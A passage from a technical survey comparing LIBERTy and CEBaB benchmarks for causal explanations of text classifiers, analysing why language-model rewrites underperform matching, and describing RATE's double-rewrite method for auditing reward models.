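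In the disease data, by contrast, the disease causes the symptoms, which a patient then describes in a post modelled on the Reddit forum DiagnoseMe. Changing a symptom doesn't change the disease, but it can change another symptom, since sensitivity to light and a blocked nose both contribute to headache. The disease is also a confounder for any two symptoms it causes.

The CV data have eight concepts besides the label, and the other two datasets have seven each. CEBaB has only four, none of which causes another. LIBERTy's texts are also far longer than a typical CEBaB review.

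### What people thought of the texts

Thirteen graduates with fluent English checked a sample of 349 single texts and 312 pairs. For each single text, they marked any concept value they could neither find nor infer, and rated the writing from 1 to 5. For each pair, they rated how likely the same person would be to write the second text in a parallel world where the concept was different.

| | Concept values present | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance to the task | Consistency | Plausibility of the pair |
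|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 97.9% | 4.75 | 4.72 | 4.80 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Disease | 100% | 4.88 | 4.90 | 4.68 | 4.92 | 4.62 |
| CV | 84.7% | 4.75 | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.92 | 4.07 |
| Average | 94.2% | 4.79 | 4.85 | 4.77 | 4.92 | 4.44 |

Toker and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.91 between annotators. They conclude that people find the texts realistic and the counterfactuals genuine, and the ratings support this for nurses and patients.

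The CV statements are weaker because they omit about one in seven concept values. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be filtering out socially sensitive details. If a statement never reveals the applicant's race, changing the race may alter the text little except through its effect on education. The reference effect would still be correct for the simulated process, but it would poorly measure how the classifier responds to race when a text states it.

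The plausibility rating also gives only limited information about off-target changes. The counterfactual in which the applicant suddenly leads teams could easily get the top rating, since someone with a different background might well have mentioned leading teams.

### Order-faithfulness as a score

LIBERTy's error distance is the average of CEBaB's three measures: L2 distance, cosine distance and norm difference. Toker and colleagues added a second score, which measures order-faithfulness on individual texts. Gat and colleagues had stated order-faithfulness as a condition on average effects.

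The score compares two concept changes for the same text, one category at a time. In this invented example, an applicant could gain either a degree or a certificate:

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: degree | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Reference: certificate | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Difference | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Explanation: degree | −0.16 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
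| Explanation: certificate | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Difference | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

The two differences have the same sign for "not recommended" and "recommended" but not for "potential hire", so the score is 2/3. Toker and colleagues average this score over all texts and all pairs of changes to different concepts, and a perfect explanation scores 1.

Each sign in a random explanation is right half the time, so the explanation scores 0.5. This holds even though the three differences in a row must add up to zero, which links their signs.

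Ties complicate this. The definition counts the entries that "agree in sign" and doesn't mention zeros. Read literally, a zero agrees only with another zero. If a share *a* of the reference differences and a share *b* of the explanation's differences are exactly zero, and the explanation is otherwise random, the expected score is

> chance score = ½ (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab

With no ties, this is 0.5. If the references have no ties but 40% of the explanation's differences are zero, it falls to 0.30. A method that always reports no effect would score 0 on references without ties. A method can therefore score below 0.5 either by ranking changes in the wrong order or by often failing to distinguish between them.

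Exact ties should be rare when a classifier returns probabilities with many decimal places. They are more likely when a model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, or when a rewrite is identical to the original text.

### Rewrites fall behind matching

The benchmark tests explanations of five models. Toker and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 (a newer relative of BERT), T5, and a small version of Qwen-2.5 (a language model from Alibaba) on the simulated texts. They prompted GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 with instructions, without fine-tuning them.

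Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the rewrites. Toker and colleagues chose a different model from GPT-4o, which had written the originals and the reference counterfactuals. The matching methods search the 500 texts set aside for them, and each estimate averages three matches. They differ in what counts as similar:

- The fine-tuned match compares embeddings from a DeBERTa model that has learned to predict the dataset's label.
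- Approx, the sampling baseline from CEBaB, looks for the required combination of predicted concepts and here accepts one mismatch if no text fits exactly.
- ConVecs, which is new in LIBERTy, also uses predicted concepts but compares their probabilities, so that an uncertain prediction counts for less.
- Two further methods use general-purpose embeddings, one from a sentence encoder and one from a DeBERTa model without fine-tuning.

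The table gives averages over the five models. Lower errors and higher order-faithfulness are better.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error: violence | Disease | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned match | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Sentence-encoder match | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
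| General DeBERTa match | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Rewrites | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Rewrites did better than every practical form of matching on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy their average error is higher than that of all five matching methods. LEACE, which erases a concept from a model's internal representation, did no better than the rewrites where Toker and colleagues could apply it. Its error on the disease data was 0.65, averaged over the three fine-tuned models.

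The averages hide large differences between the explained models:

| | Rewrites: error | Order | Approx: error | Order | Fine-tuned match: error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| T5 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

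The fine-tuned match is most impressive on DeBERTa, but it has an unusual advantage there because its encoder is also a DeBERTa model trained on the same task. The encoder and the explained model therefore probably represent the same texts as similar. For GPT-4o, the match's lead over Approx shrinks to 0.05 in error and 0.03 in order-faithfulness.

The rewrites' average order-faithfulness of 0.49 is misleadingly close to chance because it combines about 0.56 on the three fine-tuned models, slightly better than chance, with only 0.27 on Llama. For Llama on the disease data, the score is 0.10. An uninformative method would score that low if 80% of its differences were ties and the references had none, but so could rewrites that systematically reversed the order. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes, so it is safer to judge the rewrites by the fine-tuned models, where they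 still lose clearly.

Rewrites have the lowest error in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, GPT-4o screening CVs. Their error there is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the fine-tuned match.

Toker and colleagues also tested whether each method ranks the concepts correctly by their average importance across a dataset. This is easier because errors on single texts can cancel out. The rewrites put about 62% of the concept pairs in the right order, compared with 84% for the fine-tuned match. On the violence data, the rewrites reached 77%, and for GPT-4o they ordered 95% of the pairs correctly, as many as the fine-tuned match did. Rewrites may therefore give a usable answer to someone who only wants to know which concepts matter most, even when the estimates for single texts are poor.

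### Four prompts for the rewriter

A poor prompt could have put the rewrites at a disadvantage, so Toker and colleagues compared four prompts, using the CV data and the three fine-tuned models.

| Prompt | What it adds to the requested change | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Keep all other aspects unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | List all concepts; linked ones may need adjusting | 0.54 | 0.58 |
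| Fix Confounders | Keep the confounders unchanged | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | Keep the confounders; the mediators may need adjusting | 0.57 | 0.54 |

LIBERTy describes Mediators and Confounders as the best of the four and uses it for all the main results, but Fix All did better on both measures in the paper's own figures. The name Fix All is also misleading, because the printed prompt doesn't hold the other concepts fixed. It tells Gemini that some of them "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency".

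Matching is more accurate whichever prompt is used. On the same data and models, the best prompt has an average error of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for Approx and 0.28 for the fine-tuned match. Surprisingly, naming the confounders and mediators lowers the error by only 0.02 compared with a prompt that names neither. None of the prompts gives Gemini the equations, so it has to estimate how much a different gender would change someone's education.

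Calderon and Reichart have kept using rewrites, but to map how a language model itself connects concepts. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had the model repeatedly rewrite a set of texts that included 1,448 of LIBERTy's disease texts. They kept a rewrite only if the intended concept had changed and no more than one or two others had. Since they were studying the model, they didn't test whether such a filter would improve the rewrites' scores on LIBERTy.

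### Which concepts the models respond to

Since the reference effects don't depend on any explanation method, they also directly measure how strongly each model reacts to a concept. For each text, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all the output probabilities, then average these sums over the texts. They find that Llama and GPT-4o react less than the fine-tuned models, especially to race, gender and age, and suspect that the developers trained these two models to ignore such characteristics.

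GPT-4o's scores on CVs are consistent with special training on demographics. It scores 0.21 for gender and 0.42 for race, but 0.68 for education and 0.73 for experience. On the violence data, however, it scores 0.72 for race, the highest of all five models and well above the 0.48 that the simulation's own equations produce. Llama barely reacts to any concept in that dataset, scoring between 0.21 and 0.23 even for department and seniority, so its low scores for demographics are not evidence of special training.

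### Silver references

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than "gold" because the simulated process is invented and the texts are synthetic. The counterfactuals are still gold relative to that process, since they follow exactly from its equations and recorded inputs.

LIBERTy answers the objection about synthetic text by citing the human ratings and by arguing that language models write a growing share of the texts that classifiers will have to handle. The second argument is reasonable for job applications in general but less so for these. The instructions require GPT-4o to mention every concept value explicitly, which is why the marketing applicant introduces herself as "a 41-year-old Black/African American woman with nine years of experience". Few real applicants write like this, and such statements may be easier for a classifier to use than the hints in ordinary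 prose.

The causal graphs are based on published research and employment statistics, but the numbers in the equations are made up. The education equation treats race as a quantity, adding 0.4 for each step in the order Black, Hispanic, White, Asian. Toker and colleagues reply that the benchmark isn't meant to describe society. An explanation should identify what changes the classifier's output, and that is a fact about the classifier even if it was trained on unrealistic data.

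This is a good defense of the reference effects. If changing gender in the simulation raises the classifier's output by 0.2, then 0.2 is the effect of gender within that simulation. But this doesn't show that explanation methods would rank the same elsewhere. With different equations, gender could affect education much less, and a rewrite that changed only the pronouns would then be closer to the reference. Matching did better than rewriting in all three of LIBERTy's simulated worlds, but the same team designed all three with the same writing model.

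## Why the two benchmarks rank rewrites differently

Rewrites beat every practical form of matching on CEBaB but on average lost to every form of matching on LIBERTy. Four matching methods appear in both comparisons in nearly the same form, so their errors help show what changed.

| | CEBaB, one counterfactual | CEBaB, ten | LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites, no human examples | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
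| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Sentence-encoder match | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| General language-model match | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Match tuned to predict the label | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The two benchmarks differ in classifiers, texts and number of categories, so only large shifts between the columns are informative. The rewrites' error rises by more than 0.2, while the error of the first three matching methods stays about the same or falls slightly.

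The label-tuned match stands out because it did no better than a random match on CEBaB but best of all on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute its success on LIBERTy to its task-specific representations, but the CEBaB version had those too. An embedding trained to predict the rating should favour reviews with the same rating as the original, which makes effects look too small. That may account for the failure on CEBaB, but it makes the success on LIBERTy harder to explain.

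### The imitation argument

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people and language models edit. Both start from a finished text and change as little as necessary, so a language model can come very close to a human edit, especially when the text is short and simple. Comparing its rewrites with human edits therefore measures how well the model imitates human editing, not a causal effect. LIBERTy's references come from rerunning the process that generated the text, and a rewriter that relies on rules of thumb about that process gets them wrong.

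The instructions for CEBaB fit this account. Abraham and colleagues told their workers to hold every other property of the review constant, and Gat and colleagues told ChatGPT to hold the other concepts fixed. But the edits are not always as small as they could be. Many of CEBaB's human edits replaced most of the review, and in the sexism experiment by Sen and colleagues, ChatGPT changed almost five times as many words as people did.

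The argument requires people and language models to make the same mistakes on the same review, but it doesn't require their edits to be small. For example, if the lobster had been terrible, the diner might never have mentioned the decor. A crowdworker and ChatGPT will both tend to leave the decor in when they rewrite the review, so they will agree with each other even if the diner would have left it out.

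### How shared errors cancel

Toker and colleagues make this argument in words only, but the arithmetic is short. Let τ be the true effect for one text. The rewrite gives the estimate τ + *a*, and the human edit gives the reference τ + *b*, where *b* now stands for the whole error of the human edit, systematic and accidental. The benchmark sees only the difference:

> estimate − reference = (τ + a) − (τ + b) = a − b

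If the errors average zero and have typical sizes σₐ and σ_b (root mean squares) and correlation ρ, the typical measured error is

> √( σₐ² + σ_b² − 2ρσₐσ_b )

Suppose both errors have a typical size of 0.4. With a correlation of 0.8, the measured error is √(0.16 + 0.16 − 0.256), or about 0.25, so the rewrites look much better than they are. With no correlation, it is about 0.57, so they look worse than they are. The measured error is the correct 0.4 only when the correlation is 0.5.

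Scoring against human edits can reverse a ranking when one method's errors correlate with the errors in those edits. In a hypothetical case, the rewrites have a true error of 0.5, which correlates at 0.8 with the human edits' error of 0.4. The matches have a true error of 0.4, which is uncorrelated with the human error. Measured against the human edits, the rewrites have an error of 0.30 and the matches 0.57, so the rewrites rank first even though the matches are closer to the truth.

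Whether this happened on CEBaB depends on how wrong the human edits are, which nobody knows. The published scores do allow a rough calculation of how wrong they would have to be. The few-shot rewrites have an L2 distance of 0.40 from the human edits, and the best practical matching method has 0.65. Treat these averages as root mean squares, and assume that the rewrites copy the entire human error and add an unrelated error of 0.40, while the errors of the matches are unrelated to the human error. The two true errors are then equal when

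> 0.40² + σ_b² = 0.65² − σ_b²

which gives σ_b ≈ 0.36. A human edit has an error of that size if it wrongly moves about 26 percentage points of probability from one star rating to another. This is a large error, nearly as large as the measured distance between the human edits and the rewrites. Imitation could therefore account for the whole reversal, but only if the human edits are quite poor stand-ins. If they are better than that, imitation still makes the rewrites' lead look too big.

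By the same arithmetic, exact references should raise the measured error of rewrites and lower that of matches. From CEBaB to LIBERTy, the error of the rewrites did rise and that of Approx fell. This is weak support, because much else also changed between the benchmarks.

### Direct and total effects

The reversal may also arise because LIBERTy's references are total effects, whereas a rewriter that leaves the rest of the text unchanged captures only the direct effect. On CEBaB, the two effects are the same because no concept causes another.

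The prompt comparison on the CV data gives this explanation some support. The prompt that told Gemini to keep everything else unchanged did worst of the four, but only slightly, so letting Gemini change linked concepts closes little of the gap to matching. Gemini also never saw the equations, so it wasn't told how the linked concepts should change, and the prompts alone can't settle whether the explanation is right.

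Approx provides stronger evidence against this explanation. It is designed to match every other concept, including mediators, so it targets the direct effect, as the worst prompt does, yet it performs far better. It allows one mismatch, which may sometimes let a mediator change, but the method has no mechanism for selecting the right change.

The three datasets show the same pattern. Toker and colleagues' published equations show how many concepts in each dataset influence another concept besides the label. The scores below are averages over the three fine-tuned models.

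| | Concepts that influence another | Rewrites: error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 5 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| CV | 6 of 8 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Disease | 2 of 7 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

In the disease data, only sensitivity to light and a blocked nose influence another symptom, headache. For the other five symptoms, the direct and total effects are the same. Rewrites do worst on this dataset, though they should do best on it if unchanged mediators were the main problem. Mediators probably explain a small part of the rewrites' error and very little of the reversal in rankings.

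### What the rewriter can't see

Gemini also had no access to the persona or template behind each LIBERTy text. The original text already shows most of the persona and structure, which reduces the effect of this missing information.

However, the reference texts also contain changes that nobody could predict from the original. In one published pair, a psychiatric technician describes several symptoms on a medical forum, and the counterfactual removes one of them, a slight general weakness. An editor could have deleted the sentence about fatigue, but GPT-4o rewrote the whole post. It moved the headache into the paragraph about work and added that the symptoms make it hard to keep up with the "youthful energy" of a niece and nephew, which introduces a new hint of tiredness into the version without weakness.

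Such accidents raise every method's error, since a match predicts them no better than a rewrite does. They narrow the gaps between methods but shouldn't change the ranking.

Matching does have one advantage, because GPT-4o wrote the 500 candidate texts under the same instructions as the references and seems to use stock phrases. For example, both versions of the birdwatcher's post call the slight headache a "gentle but persistent discomfort". Another text with a slight headache may well use similar words, whereas Gemini has to generate its own wording. A classifier fine-tuned on 1,500 of these texts could learn to rely on the stock phrases. But this can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o and Llama had no such training, and the rewrites' errors on the disease data were even higher for them (0.79 and 0.78, against 0.50 and 0.53 for Approx).

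In CEBaB, by contrast, the references are edits of the original review, as rewrites are, while a match is another diner's review. So on each benchmark, the winning method uses the same kind of text as the references. But LIBERTy's references follow from the process it defines, apart from some noise in GPT-4o's output, whereas closeness to a human edit is valuable only if the edit is right.

### Longer texts and failed edits

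LIBERTy's texts may also be harder to rewrite when mentions of a concept are spread through the text, because a rewriter can miss some of them. Length alone doesn't predict the scores, since rewrites do best on the nurse interviews, which are the longest texts. Each concept in an interview has its own question and answer. Patients instead mention their symptoms throughout stories about work and hobbies, so a rewriter might remove one mention of fatigue but leave another.

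McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, found that precise edits of longer writing are hard. They tried to rewrite students' summaries and essays so that each would earn a different score on one criterion while staying close to the original. When they prompted a language model for a minimal edit, the similarity to the original was only about 0.31, where 1 means identical. Agreement between the intended and actual scores was 0.18 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect. Gemini may have done better than this on LIBERTy, because removing a symptom is a more specific task than changing the quality of an essay.

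Toker and colleagues had people check the reference counterfactuals, but they do not report how often the rewrites flipped the label. Failed edits could therefore explain much of the result, even without imitation. Failed edits would be easy to look for, because the concept classifiers used for matching reached 90% to 96% accuracy and could also label the rewrites.

### Texts that a model may have seen

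Abraham and colleagues published CEBaB in 2022, so the training data of later language models may include its human edits. A model that memorized these edits would produce rewrites that resemble the references because it had already seen them, so a recent model's score on CEBaB may be misleading.

Memorization is a less convincing explanation of the 2023 results. Gat and colleagues also found that rewrites beat matching on their stance-detection benchmark, where ChatGPT couldn't have memorized the references because GPT-4 had just written them. Rewrites can evidently beat matching when scored against edited references that the rewriting model hasn't seen, as the imitation argument would predict.

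### Does learning from human edits show imitation?

In the 2023 results on CEBaB, models that had learned more from human edits also scored better against them, which looks like direct evidence of imitation. Including three human examples in the prompt improved ChatGPT's score slightly, and T5 scored higher still after fine-tuning on human edits.

But the same pattern would appear if the human edits taught the model to do the task better. The examples also show what the task is, how reviewers talk about noise, and how to remove an opinion without leaving a gap. If the human edits are close to what the diners would have written, a model that learns from them also gets closer to the truth. In the notation above, training on human edits can lower *a* − *b* either by shrinking *a* or by making *a* more like *b*. We can't tell which happened from CEBaB because it doesn't measure *a* alone.

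The differences are also small. Rewrites did far better than matching even when the prompt had no examples, so any imitation that matters must come mostly from habits ChatGPT already shared with the workers.

### The theorem and the score

In 2023, Gat and colleagues proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. This is compatible with the 2026 result on LIBERTy, where rewrites scored 0.49 for order-faithfulness, close to chance.

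The theorem covers average effects, while the score of 0.49 comes from ranking concept changes on single texts. Suppose the true effects of two changes on one text differ by 0.10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.20. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the estimates are in the wrong order about 36% of the time. Averaging the estimates over 100 such texts reduces that standard deviation to 0.028, and the order is almost always right. Unbiased rewrites can therefore satisfy the theorem and still give poor rankings on single texts.

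This doesn't fully explain the rewrites' poor results, because they also did badly when Toker and colleagues ranked concepts by average importance. On the disease data, the rewrites put 48% of the concept pairs in the right order, compared with 84% for Approx and 88% for the label-tuned match. Random error affects this ranking too, especially because it uses the absolute sizes of the effects. But the matching methods worked with the same number of texts, so random error alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

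The more likely cause is a violation of the theorem's assumption that rewrite errors average to zero. Failed edits violate it, as do mediators that a rewriter wrongly leaves unchanged. Suppose gender has a total effect of 0.30 on a CV classifier, with 0.05 direct and the rest through education, and a certificate has an effect of 0.15. If the rewrites never change education, the estimated effect of gender will be 0.05 on every text, and gender will rank below the certificate no matter how many texts are added.

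LIBERTy's results therefore suggest that Gemini's rewrites were biased, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers can do some of this work without new texts. LIBERTy records every concept value, so they can separate the pairs in which only the chosen concept changed from those in which a mediator also changed. If rewrites do equally badly on both, mediators aren't the problem. Labelling the rewrites would show how many failed.

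The best test of the imitation argument would be to have people edit LIBERTy's original texts under the same instructions as Gemini. Researchers would then run the classifiers on the original, the human edit, the rewrite and the structural counterfactual. The structural counterfactual closely approximates τ, so this would measure *a*, *b* and their correlation directly. If the imitation argument is right, the human edits and rewrites will be close to each other and far from the structural counterfactual. If the human edits are close to it and the rewrites aren't, the language model is the source of the error. If both are far from the structural counterfactual and from each other, shared habits can't be the main explanation, and the length and style of the texts become more likely explanations.

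A second group of people and a second run of Gemini could receive the new values of all the mediators. The size of any improvement would show how much of the error came from not knowing the equations.

These experiments would still use simulated texts. The method that McNichols and colleagues developed for student writing might extend the test to real reviews. It relies on the fact that a language model can choose each token by adding a random number *g* to the raw score ℓ of every candidate and taking the highest total:

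> y = argmax (ℓ + g)

If *g* comes from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. For a text that a person wrote, the method draws random numbers that would have made the model produce exactly that text. It then changes the prompt, which gives new scores ℓ′, and reuses the same numbers:

> y′ = argmax (ℓ′ + βg)

With β set to 1, this roughly follows Pearl's three steps, with a language model in place of the writer. A higher β keeps the new text closer to the original. McNichols and colleagues use this to show students an improved version of their own work, and don't use it to explain classifiers.

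Applying it to CEBaB's original reviews would give each one a reference that no editor had written. If rewrites lost their lead over matching on the same reviews, that would support the imitation argument over explanations that rely on LIBERTy's texts being longer. The test would be imperfect because a language model is only a rough substitute for a diner, and its errors could correlate with those of the rewrites, just as human errors might. The random numbers are also tied to positions in the text, so inserting one word gives every later word a different random number.

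## RATE: estimating effects on reward models without human-written references

LIBERTy deals with biased edits by replacing the reference. A year earlier, Reber and colleagues tried to cancel the bias instead. They wanted to audit reward models on ordinary responses, which have no simulated process or human edits to serve as a reference. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has GPT-4o rewrite each response twice and compares the two rewrites.

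The method needs two rewrites because GPT-4o rarely makes only the requested change. It deleted stray HTML tags from a film review when told to shorten the review and change nothing else. It spelled out both abbreviations when told to lengthen the question "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?", and left them spelled out when it then shortened the result. It also corrects typos and makes the tone slightly more formal.

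A reward model may well respond to such changes. *reWordBench* (2025) found that the accuracy of leading reward models dropped substantially, sometimes to well below chance, after small changes to the input that should not affect which response is better. So the difference in reward between a response and its rewrite combines the effect of the attribute with the effect of the clean-up.

### Rewriting twice

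Take a response *x* that has the attribute, for example a long answer. Let *x₁* be GPT-4o's rewrite without the attribute, and *x₂* its rewrite of *x₁* with the attribute put back. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the formulas can omit it:

> Single-rewrite estimate = f(x) − f(x₁)
>
> Double-rewrite estimate = f(x₂) − f(x₁)

If the original lacks the attribute, *x₁* has it and *x₂* doesn't, so the estimates become f(x₁) − f(x) and f(x₁) − f(x₂). In every case, the estimate is the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it. The double-rewrite estimate does not use the original's reward.

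In an example from Reber and colleagues, the original has the attribute and scores −7.6. The rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite both score −5.6.

> Single: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
>
> Double: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Judging by the single rewrite, the attribute lowers the score by two points. But the original and the second rewrite both have the attribute, and their scores also differ by two points, so something else that changed in the rewriting must explain that difference.

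Reber and colleagues report three averages: the effect among responses that have the attribute, the effect among those that lack it, and the effect among all responses. The first two can truly differ, since making a helpful answer unhelpful may cost more reward than the reverse change gains. With single rewrites, they also differ because of the clean-up. If τ is the true effect and *p* is the reward that GPT-4o's clean-up adds, then

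> Responses with the attribute: f(x) − f(x₁) = τ − p
>
> Responses without it: f(x₁) − f(x) = τ + p

When the two groups are the same size and need the same amount of cleanup, the errors cancel in the overall average, so single rewrites are good enough for estimating it. They fail when one group is larger or needs more cleanup. Suppose the attribute has no effect, half the responses have it, and only those responses contain typos, which lower the reward by two points per response. Single rewrites then give −2 for one group and 0 for the other, for an average of −1. Double rewrites give 0 for both.

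On answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", single and double rewrites gave very different estimates of the effect of length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. With single rewrites, lengthening the four short answers raised the reward by 0.029 on average, and the four long answers scored 0.009 more on average than their shortened versions. With double rewrites, these averages were 0.004 and 0.000.

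### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average, and that it approaches the true average effect as the number of responses grows. For the proof, they divide a response into the attribute *W*, properties *Z* that rewriting leaves alone (such as topic and language), and properties ξ that it may change (such as word choice and punctuation). They then make two assumptions:

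1. Off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the edit. The properties ξ follow the same distribution whether GPT-4o is adding the attribute or removing it.
2. Off-target changes have an additive effect on the reward. The reward is a sum A(W, Z) + B(ξ), so a corrected typo is worth the same whether or not the response has the attribute.

For a response that has the attribute, the expected estimate is then

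> E[ f(x₂) − f(x₁) ] = A(1, Z) + E[B(ξ₂)] − A(0, Z) − E[B(ξ₁)] = A(1, Z) − A(0, Z)

Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, the two *B* terms cancel, which removes an error from the estimate. Shared errors also cancel on CEBaB, where a rewrite and a human edit may go wrong in the same way, but there the cancellation hides an error in the estimate.

The first assumption fails if GPT-4o adds bullet points when it lengthens an answer and writes plain sentences when it shortens one. If the extra length raises the reward by 0.1 and the bullet points raise it by 0.3, RATE will estimate the effect of length as 0.4. A third rewrite wouldn't help, because GPT-4o would again add or remove bullet points as it changed the length.

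Some evidence suggests that the direction of a rewrite matters. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite responses to add or remove behaviours. Rewrites that added a behaviour scored 9.38 for quality on average, compared with 7.97 for those that removed one. Reber and colleagues themselves found that models with safety training readily make a response more helpful but tend to resist making one less helpful.

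The second assumption fails if a stylistic change's effect on the reward depends on the attribute. GPT-4o often opens with "Certainly!", and in one example it did so before calling bouillabaisse "a disappointing example of a seafood soup". Suppose a cheerful opening adds 0.2 to the reward for praise but subtracts 0.3 from the reward for criticism. If the reward for praise is 1.0 higher than for criticism in the original style, RATE will estimate the difference as 1.5.

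That figure would still be the correct effect for responses in GPT-4o's style. This may be close to what a developer wants to know, since reward models mostly score text written by language models. But the developer's own model may write quite differently from GPT-4o.

The additivity assumption lets the effect of an off-target change depend on the prompt. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, strongly preferred lists when users asked for how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. This doesn't violate the assumption, because both rewrites answer the same prompt.

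### What the second rewrite can't restore

The second rewrite starts from the first, so it can't recover information the first one deleted, and it may keep material the first one added. Three of the printed examples show this. The rewards again come from ArmoRM. The first two examples concern helpfulness, and the third concerns length.

| Original | Reward: original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single estimate | Double estimate |
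|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of treatments for anxiety (helpful) | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |
| "Horse racing" (helpful) | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.046 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| Advantages of solid-state drives (short) | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |

To make the summary about anxiety unhelpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When it then had to make this sentence helpful, it asked for more details about the pills. The double-rewrite estimate implies that helpfulness slightly lowers the reward. The single-rewrite estimate is surely closer to the truth, even if it includes some clean-up.

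One response consists only of the words "Horse racing", which presumably counts as helpful because the prompt asked for a short answer. Reber and colleagues did not give GPT-4o the prompts, so it could not take this into account. Its unhelpful version is a definition of horse racing, and its helpful version is a more enthusiastic definition. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the prompt could be a problem for complex attributes such as helpfulness.

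In the third example, the original lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage. The second rewrite is meant to be short, but it still explains that the drives come in smaller sizes than hard disks and suit compact devices. The two rewrites therefore differ too little in length, which makes the estimated effect too small. The original also had untidy formatting, so the single-rewrite estimate is probably too large.

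Seven of the eight randomly chosen helpfulness examples start from a helpful response. Their average effect is 0.038 with single rewrites and almost exactly zero with double rewrites. Seven texts are too few to establish the size of the bias, but in three of them the "helpful" second rewrite scores lower than the unhelpful first rewrite. For attributes that depend on content, double rewriting can replace one bias with another.

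Rewriting twice also gives GPT-4o two chances to fail to make the intended change. If each rewrite independently fails 10% of the time, a single-rewrite estimate recovers 90% of the true effect and a double-rewrite estimate recovers 81%.

Wang and colleagues avoid the chain by making both rewrites directly from the original, one with the attribute and one without:

> estimate = f(rewrite with the attribute) − f(rewrite without it)

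For the anxiety summary, the helpful version would then start from the full text. The drawback is that one of the two instructions asks for something the response already has, so a rewriter may return that response almost unchanged, typos included, while cleaning up the other one. Wang and colleagues also use rewriters from three companies, reasoning that different models are less likely to make the same off-target changes. They say they still can't guarantee that the rewrites change only the attribute.

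Some attributes don't apply to every text. One response in the data asks whether the user wants to fold clothes "so that they're always the same size", which is neither positive nor negative. After two rewrites for sentiment, the text called the clothes "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples, and used only datasets in which the attribute consistently made sense.

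### Tests with an expected effect of zero

Reber and colleagues note that the quality of a counterfactual "has no ground truth". They had no human-edited pairs to compare against, so they tested RATE on attributes whose true effect they could assume.

In one test, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. GPT-4o changed "Boy what a dud" to "Oh boy, what a dud" and then back to "Boy, what a dud", with a comma that the original lacked. To create a misleading correlation, Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel.

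The difference in average reward between the two groups then includes the effect of the typos as well as any effect of the vowel. Single rewrites have the same problem because GPT-4o corrects the typos while it changes the first word. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

One of the printed reviews begins "In the tilte I write that the story is ludicrous". GPT-4o was supposed to make it start with a consonant, but it left "In" as the first word and only corrected "tilte", an off-target change. Such a failure does not harm the double-rewrite estimate in a test where the true effect is zero.

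The second test used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward model and the length of film reviews as the attribute. The classifier is very accurate, so Reber and colleagues assumed that making a review longer should barely change its positive score. They made eleven versions of the dataset, each with more than 9,000 reviews. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are long. The correlation between length and positive sentiment grows with each version until every positive review is long and every negative one is short.

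The simple comparison between long and short reviews attributes the effect of sentiment to length, just as it attributed the effect of service to food in the made-up restaurant example. As the correlation between length and sentiment grew, the simple comparison gave a large estimate for the effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

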